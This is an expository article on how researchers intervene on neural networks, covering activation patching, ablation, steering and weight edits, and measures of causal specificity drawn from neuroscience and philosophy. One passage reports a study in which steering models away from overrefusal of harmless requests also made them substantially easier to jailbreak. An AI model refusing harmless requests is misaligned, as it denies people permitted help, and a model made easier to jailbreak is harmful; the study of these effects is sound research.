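# Comparing Interventions on Neural Networks by Specificity, Timing and Reversibility

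## Ways of intervening on a neural network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, are set during training. Because no programmer chose the weights and the intermediate results have no labels, researchers study what a part of the network does by changing it and observing the effect on the output. A deliberate change to the intermediate results or the weights is called an intervention. Interventions are the main experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

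Four kinds of intervention are in common use. Activation patching replaces an intermediate result in one run with the corresponding result from another run. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Steering adds a direction to the network's internal state, and a weight edit changes the network itself. Three criteria for comparing them come from neuroscience, where interventions have a much longer history: how specific an intervention is, how precisely the experimenter can time it, and whether the experimenter can undo it and its effects. Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

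### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given "The Colosseum is in", a capable model assigns a high probability to "Rome". One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

At the start of the pass the model looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the language model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues examined in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Each layer contains an attention part, which carries information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

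h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the vector at token position t after layer l, a(l, t) is the attention output and m(l, t) is the MLP output. The vector h is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. All these vectors are activations, which vary with the input, while the weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

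p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Rome" lies 3 above that of "Paris", then "Rome" is about twenty times as probable (e³ ≈ 20), whatever the other logits are. Many experiments for this reason report a logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

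Attention uses several heads in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. As McGrath and colleagues point out, activations at one position therefore never cause activations at an earlier position, and a change at one position can reach another only through an attention head. For example, altering the residual stream at "Colosseum" can affect the later positions "is" and "in", but not the earlier position "The".

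To generate more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again. Later tokens cannot alter the computation at earlier positions, so the software caches the keys and values from those positions, and each new token attends to the cached copies. If a researcher changes the residual stream at "Colosseum" while the model processes the prompt, and then switches the change off, every later token can still attend to the keys and values that the layers above the change computed from the altered vector.

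### Replacing and removing activations

An intervention's site is the layer, token position, and component or direction where it acts. Researchers usually intervene there with a hook, a few lines of code that run when the forward pass reaches the site and change the activations before the pass continues.

Activation patching needs two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one:

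a(x) ← a(x′)

where x is the Colosseum prompt, x′ the Louvre prompt, and a the activation at the chosen site, say the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name. Everything downstream of the site recomputes. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the site carried information about the landmark. A sweep over all layers and positions then gives a map of where that information sits during the pass.

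The second prompt determines which properties the test can locate. Both sentences are in English and both need a place to complete them, so swapping activations between them doesn't change either property. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would locate the activations that carry the prompt's language. Pairing a sentence ending in "in the city of" with one ending in "in the country of" would locate those that carry the choice of attribute.

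Patching can run in two directions, which test different things. Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the original activation was needed to keep the answer "Rome". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is enough to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it because the other is still corrupted. If either one is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, and corrupting only one does no harm. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit, the set of components that jointly produce a behaviour.

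If patching a site is enough to restore the answer, the site carries the answer but may not compute it. An activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier computation, so copying it from the Colosseum run may restore "Rome" even if the network linked the landmark to its city many layers before.

Patching scores also need careful interpretation. Suppose that the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and that a denoising patch brings it to +2. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 units separating the two runs, so it scores 75%. But a patch that merely destroyed all information about both cities would bring the difference to 0 and score 50%.

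Ablation dispenses with the matched prompt and takes the component's contribution away. Three replacement values are common:

- zero ablation: a(x) ← 0
- mean ablation: a(x) ← the average of a over a set of inputs
- resample ablation: a(x) ← a(x″), where x″ is an unrelated input drawn at random

In the running example, a researcher might overwrite the output of one attention head at the final position of "The Colosseum is in" with zeros, with the head's average output over a thousand sentences, or with its output on a sentence about baseball. If "Rome" loses probability, the head mattered for this prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda treat resample ablation as another name for noising. It is still worth distinguishing resample ablation from patching, because a patch takes the new value from a prompt built to differ in one respect, whereas a resample ablation takes it from a prompt that may differ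 in every respect.

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. Zero has no special meaning inside most networks, and the later layers may never have received it in training, so a collapse after zero ablation can reflect the unfamiliar value as much as the loss of the component. Mean ablation replaces an activation with the average activation, while resample ablation substitutes activations from other inputs and averages the effects. Suppose a component outputs +2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half, and a later layer squares that output. Mean ablation gives the later layer 0, which the component never produces, and the layer returns 0. Resampling gives it +2 or −2, and it returns 4 every time. McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling because every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally, though single draws were noisy enough that they used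 15 alternative prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the outcome of an ablation depends on the replacement value, the metric and the set of reference inputs, and that researchers often leave these choices unstated.

### Adding a direction and editing the weights

Patching and ablation serve mostly to find out how a network works. Steering serves to make it behave differently. The researcher adds a vector to the residual stream:

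h′ = h + cv

where v is the steering vector and the number c sets its strength. A negative c pushes the other way. The usual recipe for v, which *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) spells out, takes pairs of prompts that differ in the wanted property, records the residual stream at the last token of each, and averages the differences:

v = average of [h(x₊) − h(x₋)]

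In the running example, x₊ could range over sentences about Paris landmarks and x₋ over sentences about Rome landmarks. Adding the result while the model processes "The Colosseum is in" should raise the probability of "Paris".

Versions of the recipe differ in where and for how long they act. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common ones. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads. It trains a simple classifier on each head's activations and selects the heads whose classifiers best separate true from false answers. A typical implementation, such as the one in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a study of models that control robots, computes the vector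 in advance and adds it through a hook at every forward pass, leaving the weights unchanged.

Patching replaces the vector at a site with a fixed value, while steering shifts the existing vector h, so the component of h along v grows by the same amount whatever its original size. The size of the shift is hard to compare across studies because the residual stream's typical length varies with depth and between models. If v has length 1 and c is 10, the added vector is a fifth as long as a residual stream of length 50 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports both the raw coefficient and the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of each token's own vector.

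A weight edit changes a matrix W of the network for good:

W′ = W + ΔW

Continued training produces one kind of ΔW, spread over many matrices. A researcher can also compute a small ΔW directly. Let k be the vector that enters one MLP matrix when the model processes "Colosseum", and let r be an output that would lead the later layers to "Paris". The simplest edit that does the job is

ΔW = (r − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

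since W′k = Wk + (r − Wk) = r. For any other input q the same matrix now gives Wq + (r − Wk)(kᵀq)/(kᵀk). The output changes for every q that overlaps with k, in proportion to the overlap, and stays put only where the two are perpendicular. Published methods refine the update to disturb other inputs less. Unlike a steering vector, which shifts whatever passes the site, the edit acts strongly on some inputs and hardly at all on others, and it acts on all of them until someone puts the old weights back.

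These methods answer different questions. A researcher ablates or noises a component to learn whether the network needs it, denoises it to learn whether it is sufficient, and steers or edits it to learn whether it can be used to control the network's behaviour. Answering one question does not settle the others. Hase and colleagues, as cited in the MambaVision study, found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If changing some activations changes the refusal rate, a researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new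 kinds of prompt.

### The criteria in neuroscience

Questions about what is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour are older than neural networks. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* (Klink, Aubry and colleagues, 2021) describes perturbing the brain as the way to show that a piece of tissue is necessary or sufficient, which observation alone cannot do. The first method was the lesion, natural or surgical, and much of the field's later history consists of attempts to improve on lesions in specificity, timing and reversibility.

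*The Optogenetic Revolution in Cerebellar Investigations* (Prestori, Montagna and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of silencing neurons by specificity, timing and reversibility. Electrical lesions are hard to confine and impossible to reverse. Drugs lack precision in time and may not wear off completely. Cooling a region with cold solution is imprecise in space and time. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch the cells on or off with light. The paper rates this method as more specific, more precisely timed and more reversible than the others. Chemogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to a designed drug instead of to light. *Application of Optogenetics in Neurodegenerative Diseases* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) rates it as equally specific, and as reversible once the drug has left the body, but slower, because the drug has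 to arrive and clear. The times given below for drugs and cooling are rules of thumb that vary with the compound, dose and equipment.

| Method | Acts on | Time scale | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | A region | Permanent | No |
| Drug | A region | Minutes to hours | Mostly, not always fully |
| Cooling | A region, with blurred edges | Minutes | Yes, on rewarming |
| Chemogenetics | Chosen cell types | Minutes to hours | Yes, once the compound clears |
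| Optogenetics | Chosen cell types | Milliseconds | Yes, when the light goes off |

Even the best of these tools is imprecise by a programmer's standards. Prestori and colleagues note that the experimenter cannot set the current in a single neuron, and that every cell carrying the protein responds to the light, including cells that would never normally fire together.

Interpretability researchers have adopted the comparison with neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation as the counterpart of the lesion study, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) pairs activation patching with optogenetics. The parallels are loose. An ablation applied through a hook resembles a lesion in what it removes, but it can last for a single forward pass, so its timing and reversibility are closer to those of optogenetics.

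*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists ways in which his job is easier than a neuroscientist's, though he admits to knowing little about neuroscience. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise or fatigue. He has the strength of every connection as well as the wiring diagram, and colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network. He grants that optogenetics lets neuroscientists temporarily switch neurons off or force them to fire, but argues that the same manipulations are trivial in artificial networks, where researchers can also edit individual parameters. His examples include an image generator that stops drawing trees or windows when researchers ablate certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that researchers made blind to one particular enemy without impairing its other skills.

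In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah counts among his blessings that one can ablate neurons and edit connections, "and then you can undo those changes". He adds that the work is "really hard" despite all these advantages.

### Why exact control is not enough

On Olah's account, specificity, timing and reversibility should not distinguish one intervention on an artificial neural network from another. A researcher can set any single number at any step of any forward pass and later restore it exactly. By that standard, patching, ablation, steering and weight edits are all perfectly specific, timed and reversible.

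That standard applies to the site of the intervention, but researchers want to control the effect, which also depends on what the rest of the network computes from the altered numbers. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out the consequences for the simplest case, in which a component A feeds a component B. The experimenter sets A's value, and the network then computes B's.

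Patching one site at a time can miss an interaction between two sites, however specific each patch is. Suppose sites A and B, with values a and b, are both 0 on the clean prompt, and B copies A. One hypothesis is that the output is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a). If we patch A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both hypotheses predict 2. If we patch B to 1, A stays at 0, and both predict 1. No single-site patch can distinguish the hypotheses, but setting A to 1 while holding B at 0 can, because the first then predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

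In trained models, the insensitivity of single-site patching is a matter of degree. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs across three language models and found none in which single-site patching was completely insensitive to a hypothesis of the class they tested. In 171 of the runs, though, the interaction that the connection predicts gave a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when they patched both sites together. They also checked one connection in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, which completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In the median run, changing the upstream head changed the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the single-site measurement was a good guide for that connection. They treat this last result as exploratory, and it may not hold for other circuits.

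An intervention can have effects beyond the site it changes, which matters for each of the criteria. Even a precise change is less specific if it works through an unintended pathway. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case that Makelov and colleagues constructed, in which a patch along one direction changed the model's answer by activating a pathway that was inactive in normal runs. The behaviour changed as planned, but the explanation behind the patch was wrong. Other parts of the network may also compensate for an intervention. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers changed their own output and made up for much of the loss. Klink and colleagues report that focal brain lesions can similarly alter connectivity in distant regions.

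A hook can be switched on and off at exact moments, but its effects outlast it, because the cache keeps the altered keys and values and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Removing the hook therefore restores the original computation for a new prompt, but not for a conversation that already contains the steered text. Restoring a saved copy of the weights reverses an edit exactly, whereas further training meant to reverse it may restore the old answers without restoring the old weights. The effect of a change can also depend on how long it has been in place. A network that continues training after an ablation can adapt to the loss, much as songbirds regain their song after permanent damage to a brain area, even though briefly silencing that area disrupts it.

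## What specificity can mean

A researcher who calls an intervention specific may be making any of four claims:

- The site is narrow: the researcher changes few neurons, directions, layers or token positions.
- Side effects are few: apart from the target effect, little in the model's behaviour or internal variables changes.
- The effect depends on the direction: an equally strong push in another direction would not produce it.
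- The researcher has fine control: different settings of the intervention produce different, predictable effects.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, because an intervention can satisfy one and fail another.

### Where the claims come apart

Ablating a few neurons can destroy a language model's ability to predict text. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons that would do this. They added noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons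 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. In a model with 72 billion parameters, zeroing three of its 1.1 billion neurons was enough to cause a collapse.

When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron zeroed and 0.46 with two, then fell to 0.000005 with three. They chose these neurons because zeroing them does so much harm, so most neurons are not like them. Still, intervening on a very narrow site can have very large side effects, in this case the loss of language.

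How narrow a site is also depends on what one counts. Adding a steering vector at one layer and one token position moves the residual stream there along a single direction, but usually changes all of the thousands of numbers that make it up.

An intervention can have few side effects and still not allow fine control. The ablation that blinded Olah's game-playing agent to one enemy did so without harming its other skills, but it is either on or off, so an experimenter can't use it to make the agent notice the enemy slightly less often.

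How specific an intervention appears depends on which side effects are tested. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) defines specificity as changing only the intended property and tests it at three levels. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, and control specificity means preserving behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example under a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). Goyal and Daumé steered models away from overrefusal, the habit of declining harmless requests such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models largely kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. The first two tests alone would therefore have suggested that the steering was specific, but the models also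 became substantially easier to jailbreak.

An effect can also come from a narrow site without depending much on the direction added there. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models a list of worked examples with the answers shuffled, then added a steering vector at one layer and one token position to restore the correct task. They compared the result with the improvement from patching in activations from a correct prompt at that layer and every later one. In a Llama model, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation achieved 82% of this improvement, while four other directions of equal length achieved at most 8.5%. In a Qwen model, the vector for turning verbs into the past tense achieved 54%, but three other directions achieved 61% to 67%. Two of those three came from the same task, so their success is not very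 surprising, but the third was another task's steering vector. A random direction achieved 17.5%, so direction still mattered in Qwen, but the effect was not specific to the chosen vector.

Another experiment by Shih and colleagues produced an effect that depends strongly on direction but offers little control. They trained a model to follow a state through a series of moves and to write the state down after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one written state, they changed the activations to flip this bit without changing the visible text. The model then applied the next move to the flipped state on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. Comparable edits in random directions had this effect on about 2% of items. Control is limited because the edit can only set one bit to 0 or 1.

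### Switches and dials

The idea of fine control comes from the philosophy of biology. A cell needs many things to make a protein, and philosophers disagree about whether DNA has a special role among them. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) reviews the debate, beginning with an answer Kenneth Waters gave in 2007. Different changes to a DNA sequence produce many different RNA molecules, while changes to the polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, mostly just slow or stop the copying.

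James Woodward made this idea more precise in 2010, using a radio as an example. The on/off switch determines whether the radio plays, while the tuning dial determines which station it plays. He defines a cause's influence over an effect as fine-grained to the extent that each setting of the cause leads to one state of the effect, few settings lead to the same state, and most states have a setting that produces them. Ideally, many settings match many outcomes one to one.

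Woodward distinguishes this from a second sense of specificity, in which one kind of cause has one kind of effect. Ferreira Ruiz gives the example of smoking, which isn't specific in this sense because it causes heart disease as well as lung cancer, and asbestos also causes lung cancer. Interventions on networks can fail to be specific in the same two ways. A steering vector that changes both the language and the accuracy of an answer has more than one effect. If several directions change the answer equally well, as in Qwen, the effect has more than one cause. The claims that an intervention has few side effects and that its effect depends on the direction therefore correspond roughly to the two halves of Woodward's one-to-one relation.

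He separates both senses from stability and proportionality. A causal relation is stable if it persists when background conditions change. A steering vector that sets the formality of emails very precisely but doesn't affect the formality of legal documents gives fine control with little stability. The jailbreak test of Goyal and Daumé is largely a test of stability, since it checks whether a result obtained on ordinary prompts holds on unusual ones. Proportionality concerns how detailed the description of the cause should be. If every steering strength above 5 turns the answer into Spanish, "a strength above 5" is a better description than "a strength of 7.3", because the extra detail makes no difference.

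### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned fine-grained influence into a number. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an effect E takes each value e with probability p(e), its entropy is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

and the unit is the bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, because two yes/no questions are enough to identify the outcome.

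The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is the mutual information between interventions on C and the value of E:

I = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect before we know which setting the experimenter chose. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. The notation do(C) means that the experimenter sets C rather than observing it. The difference matters because a neuron's activity may be correlated with French answers only because French prompts cause both. We could then use the neuron's activity to help predict the answer's language, but forcing the neuron on might not change the answer.

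Suppose that ablating an attention head always changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", and that the model always answers "Rome" otherwise. If the experimenter ablates the head in half of all runs, H(E) is 1 bit. Knowing whether the head was ablated removes all the uncertainty, so I = 1 bit. If the experimenter ablates it in one run out of ten, the result is

I = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

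although neither the network nor the ablation has changed.

Suppose the experimenter steers with four equally likely strengths. If each strength leads to a different outcome, the score is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, H(E) and the score are both 0, however different the strengths are.

Trained networks often fall between these extremes. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) switched off neurons associated with particular languages by overwriting their activations with a fixed number. In the model Mistral-Nemo, values from 0 to −2 did not have the required effect, and the paper used −2.5. An experimenter might choose equally often among 0, −1, −2 and −2.5 and record only whether the effect appears. If it appears only at −2.5, and does so every time, the other three settings share one outcome and the score is 0.81 bits, compared with 2 bits for four distinct outcomes.

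Unreliable effects lower the score as well. In the state-tracking experiment, the model followed the flipped bit on 80% of items after the real edit and on about 2% after a random one. An experimenter who chose between those two edits with equal probability would get 0.54 bits of control over whether the model follows the flip. In the other version of the task, where the model followed the flip on 91% of items after the real edit instead of 80%, the figure is 0.71 bits.

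The score depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting, and Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. The experimenter can avoid choosing a distribution by reporting the highest score that any distribution gives, which information theorists call the channel capacity, but must still decide which settings to include. The channel capacity for the head ablation above is 1 bit.

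The experimenter also chooses the effect variable. Suppose four steering strengths produce four levels of formality. Recording the exact level gives 2 bits, sorting the answers into two equal groups, formal and informal, gives 1 bit, and recording only whether the answer is correct may give none. The measure also treats all differences alike, so four strengths that produced four distinguishable kinds of gibberish would score 2 bits. The score is meaningful only if the effect variable captures the behaviour that the experimenter wants to control.

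Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) describe earlier work that adapted the measure to interpretable machine learning models under the name "causal information gain".

### Equal scores for different relations

Ferreira Ruiz argues that fine-grained influence itself combines two independent properties, which she calls repertoire and connectedness. Repertoire is the number of possible states of the cause and the effect, and connectedness is how closely the two sets of states match. A switch has a tiny repertoire but perfect connectedness, so it can count as the least or the most specific kind of cause, depending on the property considered. Mutual information doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because quite different relations can receive the same score.

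The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat makes a related complaint. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that earlier formal work mostly measured range of influence, and he proposes a second quantity for the one-to-one sense:

VI = H(E | do(C)) + H(C | E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect given the setting, and the second is the uncertainty about the setting given the effect. Both terms are 0 if each setting has exactly one effect and each effect comes from exactly one setting. A higher value means a less specific relation. The following cases assume that all settings are equally likely.

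| Intervention | Mutual information | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation on or off, two distinct answers | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four strengths, four distinct outcomes | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Four strengths, two outcomes shared equally | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ablation on or off, each giving one of its own two answers at random | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four strengths, one outcome | 0 bits | 2 bits |

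Mutual information gives the clean ablation the same score as four strengths that share two outcomes, while variation of information gives them different scores. But variation of information gives the same score to two settings with two outcomes and four settings with four outcomes, so Bourrat uses both measures. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) builds on this work and assigns separate measures to proportionality and causal influence.

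Neither number measures side effects, even though Woodward's one-to-one sense seems to cover them. Bourrat's version concerns how the values of one cause match the values of one effect, whereas the smoking example concerns how many different effects a cause has. Suppose an ablation changes the answer and also ruins the grammar. If we record both, the ablated model always gives the wrong answer in bad grammar, and the intact model always gives the right answer in good grammar. Two settings still lead to two outcomes, so mutual information is still 1 bit and variation of information is still 0. To find the side effect, the researcher has to measure the change in grammar separately.

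### Which settings should count

The choice of settings can reverse a comparison. One case that Griffiths and colleagues examined is the fruit-fly gene DSCAM. Cells can make 38,016 different proteins from this gene by splicing, which means cutting up its RNA copy and joining the pieces in different ways. Neurons in one fly's brain all carry the same DNA, so the DNA scores 0 bits there, while splicing scores log₂ 38,016 ≈ 15.2 bits.

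Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects that a score based on actual variation depends too heavily on the population one happens to study. Counting every physically possible variation is no better, because it admits absurd cases, such as splicing machinery that changes its targets after each cut. He would count only "biologically normal" interventions: changes that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability, and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. By that standard DNA scores higher than splicing. Two substitutions in a protein of 333 amino acids already give

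log₂(333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits

and if every possible sequence of that length counted, the figure would exceed 1,400 bits.

For a neural network, the nearest equivalent of a biologically normal intervention is a change no larger than those that ordinary inputs produce. Steering often makes much larger changes. Shih and colleagues compared their steering vectors with the typical difference between the activations on a shuffled prompt and on a correct one. The vectors were 77 times as long as this difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effects fell from 54% and 82% of the reference improvement to less than 2%. How much control an experimenter finds in either model therefore depends on whether changes larger than the natural size are allowed.

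Weber's restriction makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which variables the network uses in normal operation. For someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, the only reason to stay within the natural range is that large interventions may do damage. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which low steering strengths changed behaviour and preserved capabilities, while higher strengths increasingly reduced performance. The side effects a user will accept therefore limit how strongly they can steer the model, and so how much control they have over it.

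An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between steering and ablation. A model writes formal answers and solves 90% of a set of arithmetic problems. Ablating one attention head makes the answers informal and lowers the arithmetic score to 89%. Steering offers four strengths, counting zero, and each produces a different level of formality:

| Setting | Formality | Arithmetic score |
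|---|---|---|
| Head ablated | Informal | 89% |
| Steering strength 0 | Formal | 90% |
| Steering strength 1 | Neutral | 88% |
| Steering strength 2 | Informal | 80% |
| Steering strength 3 | Slangy | 70% |

If all settings are equally likely, steering gives 2 bits of control over formality and ablation gives 1 bit. But making the answers informal lowers the arithmetic score by ten points with steering and by one point with ablation. If the user won't accept a loss of more than five points, only strengths 0 and 1 remain, and steering also gives 1 bit. In another model, ablation might do the greater damage, as it did with the three neurons in Gemma-7B. The claim that steering is more specific than ablation is therefore incomplete, because in this example steering gives finer control over formality but ablation has smaller side effects on arithmetic.

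## Whether only the intended internal variable changes

The intended change in output is weak evidence of what an intervention changed inside the network. For example, a researcher might edit the activations that carry the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural) and see the model switch its verb from "locks" to "lock". The edit may have changed only the subject's number, changed another noun's number as well, or raised the probability of "lock" without changing any noun's number. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a way to read the network's internal variables before and after the edit.

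### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers usually measure what an intervention changed with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A probe for subject number, for example, takes the activation vector at some site and outputs one probability for singular and one for plural. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use these probabilities to score interventions. They score each edit with a separate validation probe rather than the probe that helped to build it. They train the validation probe on sentences in which the subject's number and the other noun's number are statistically independent, because otherwise the probe for one noun could partly rely on the other.

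The scores use total variation, a measure of distance between two probability distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output after the edit, P, comes to the goal, P\*. If the edit should set the property to a new value, P\* gives that value a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − TV(P, P\*)

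If the edit should erase a property that has k possible values, P\* gives each value a probability of 1/k, and

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × TV(P, P\*)

The extra factor is there because no distribution lies further than 1 − 1/k from the uniform one. Selectivity compares the probe's output for some other property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − TV(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the larger of max(P_before) and 1 − min(P_before), so that the score stays between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

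reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural in a sentence whose second noun is plural. After the edit, the probe assigns "plural subject" a probability of 0.8. The target was 1, so completeness is 0.8. The probability that the second noun is plural has also fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, a shift of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67 and reliability is 0.73. If the edit had been meant to erase the subject's number, the target would have been 0.5, and the same probability of 0.8 would give a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

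An edit that does nothing scores 1 for selectivity and 0 for completeness. The arithmetic mean of these scores is still 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.

### Erasing a variable and setting it

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in text, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target variable was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy". The methods were supposed to leave unchanged the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", which shouldn't affect the verb.

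Two of the methods, INLP and RLACE, erase subject number. INLP repeatedly trains linear classifiers for the number and removes the directions they use, while RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal prevents any linear classifier from recovering the number. The other four methods set the number to its opposite value. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their decision boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the activation using the gradient of a nonlinear probe until the probe outputs the opposite number. The scores below are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

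| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Set | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Set | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Set | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Set | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The erasing methods affected the other noun least, but the probe still predicted the subject's number fairly confidently after erasure. INLP and AlterRep share their classifiers, so the gap between them must come from the fact that INLP erases the number while AlterRep sets it. Canby and colleagues suspect a problem with erasure itself. An English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence produces an activation for a subject without number, and the probe was never trained on one. Its confident output on an erased activation may therefore mean that the number is still there, or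 only that the probe works badly on unfamiliar input. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the low completeness of erasure is weaker evidence against it than it appears in the table.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the layer. The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the erasing methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Beyond a certain point, making an edit stronger increased completeness but reduced selectivity.

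Engineers first developed FGSM and PGD to make classifiers fail, so a setting method that changes a probe's output may only have exploited a weakness in the probe without changing the network's own variable. A separate validation probe reduces this risk but may share the weakness. BERT's verb predictions provide an independent check. Without intervention, BERT gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 98.6% of sentences. For most intervention strengths, AlterRep made the wrong verb more probable in almost all sentences, as expected if it had flipped the subject's number in BERT's representation.

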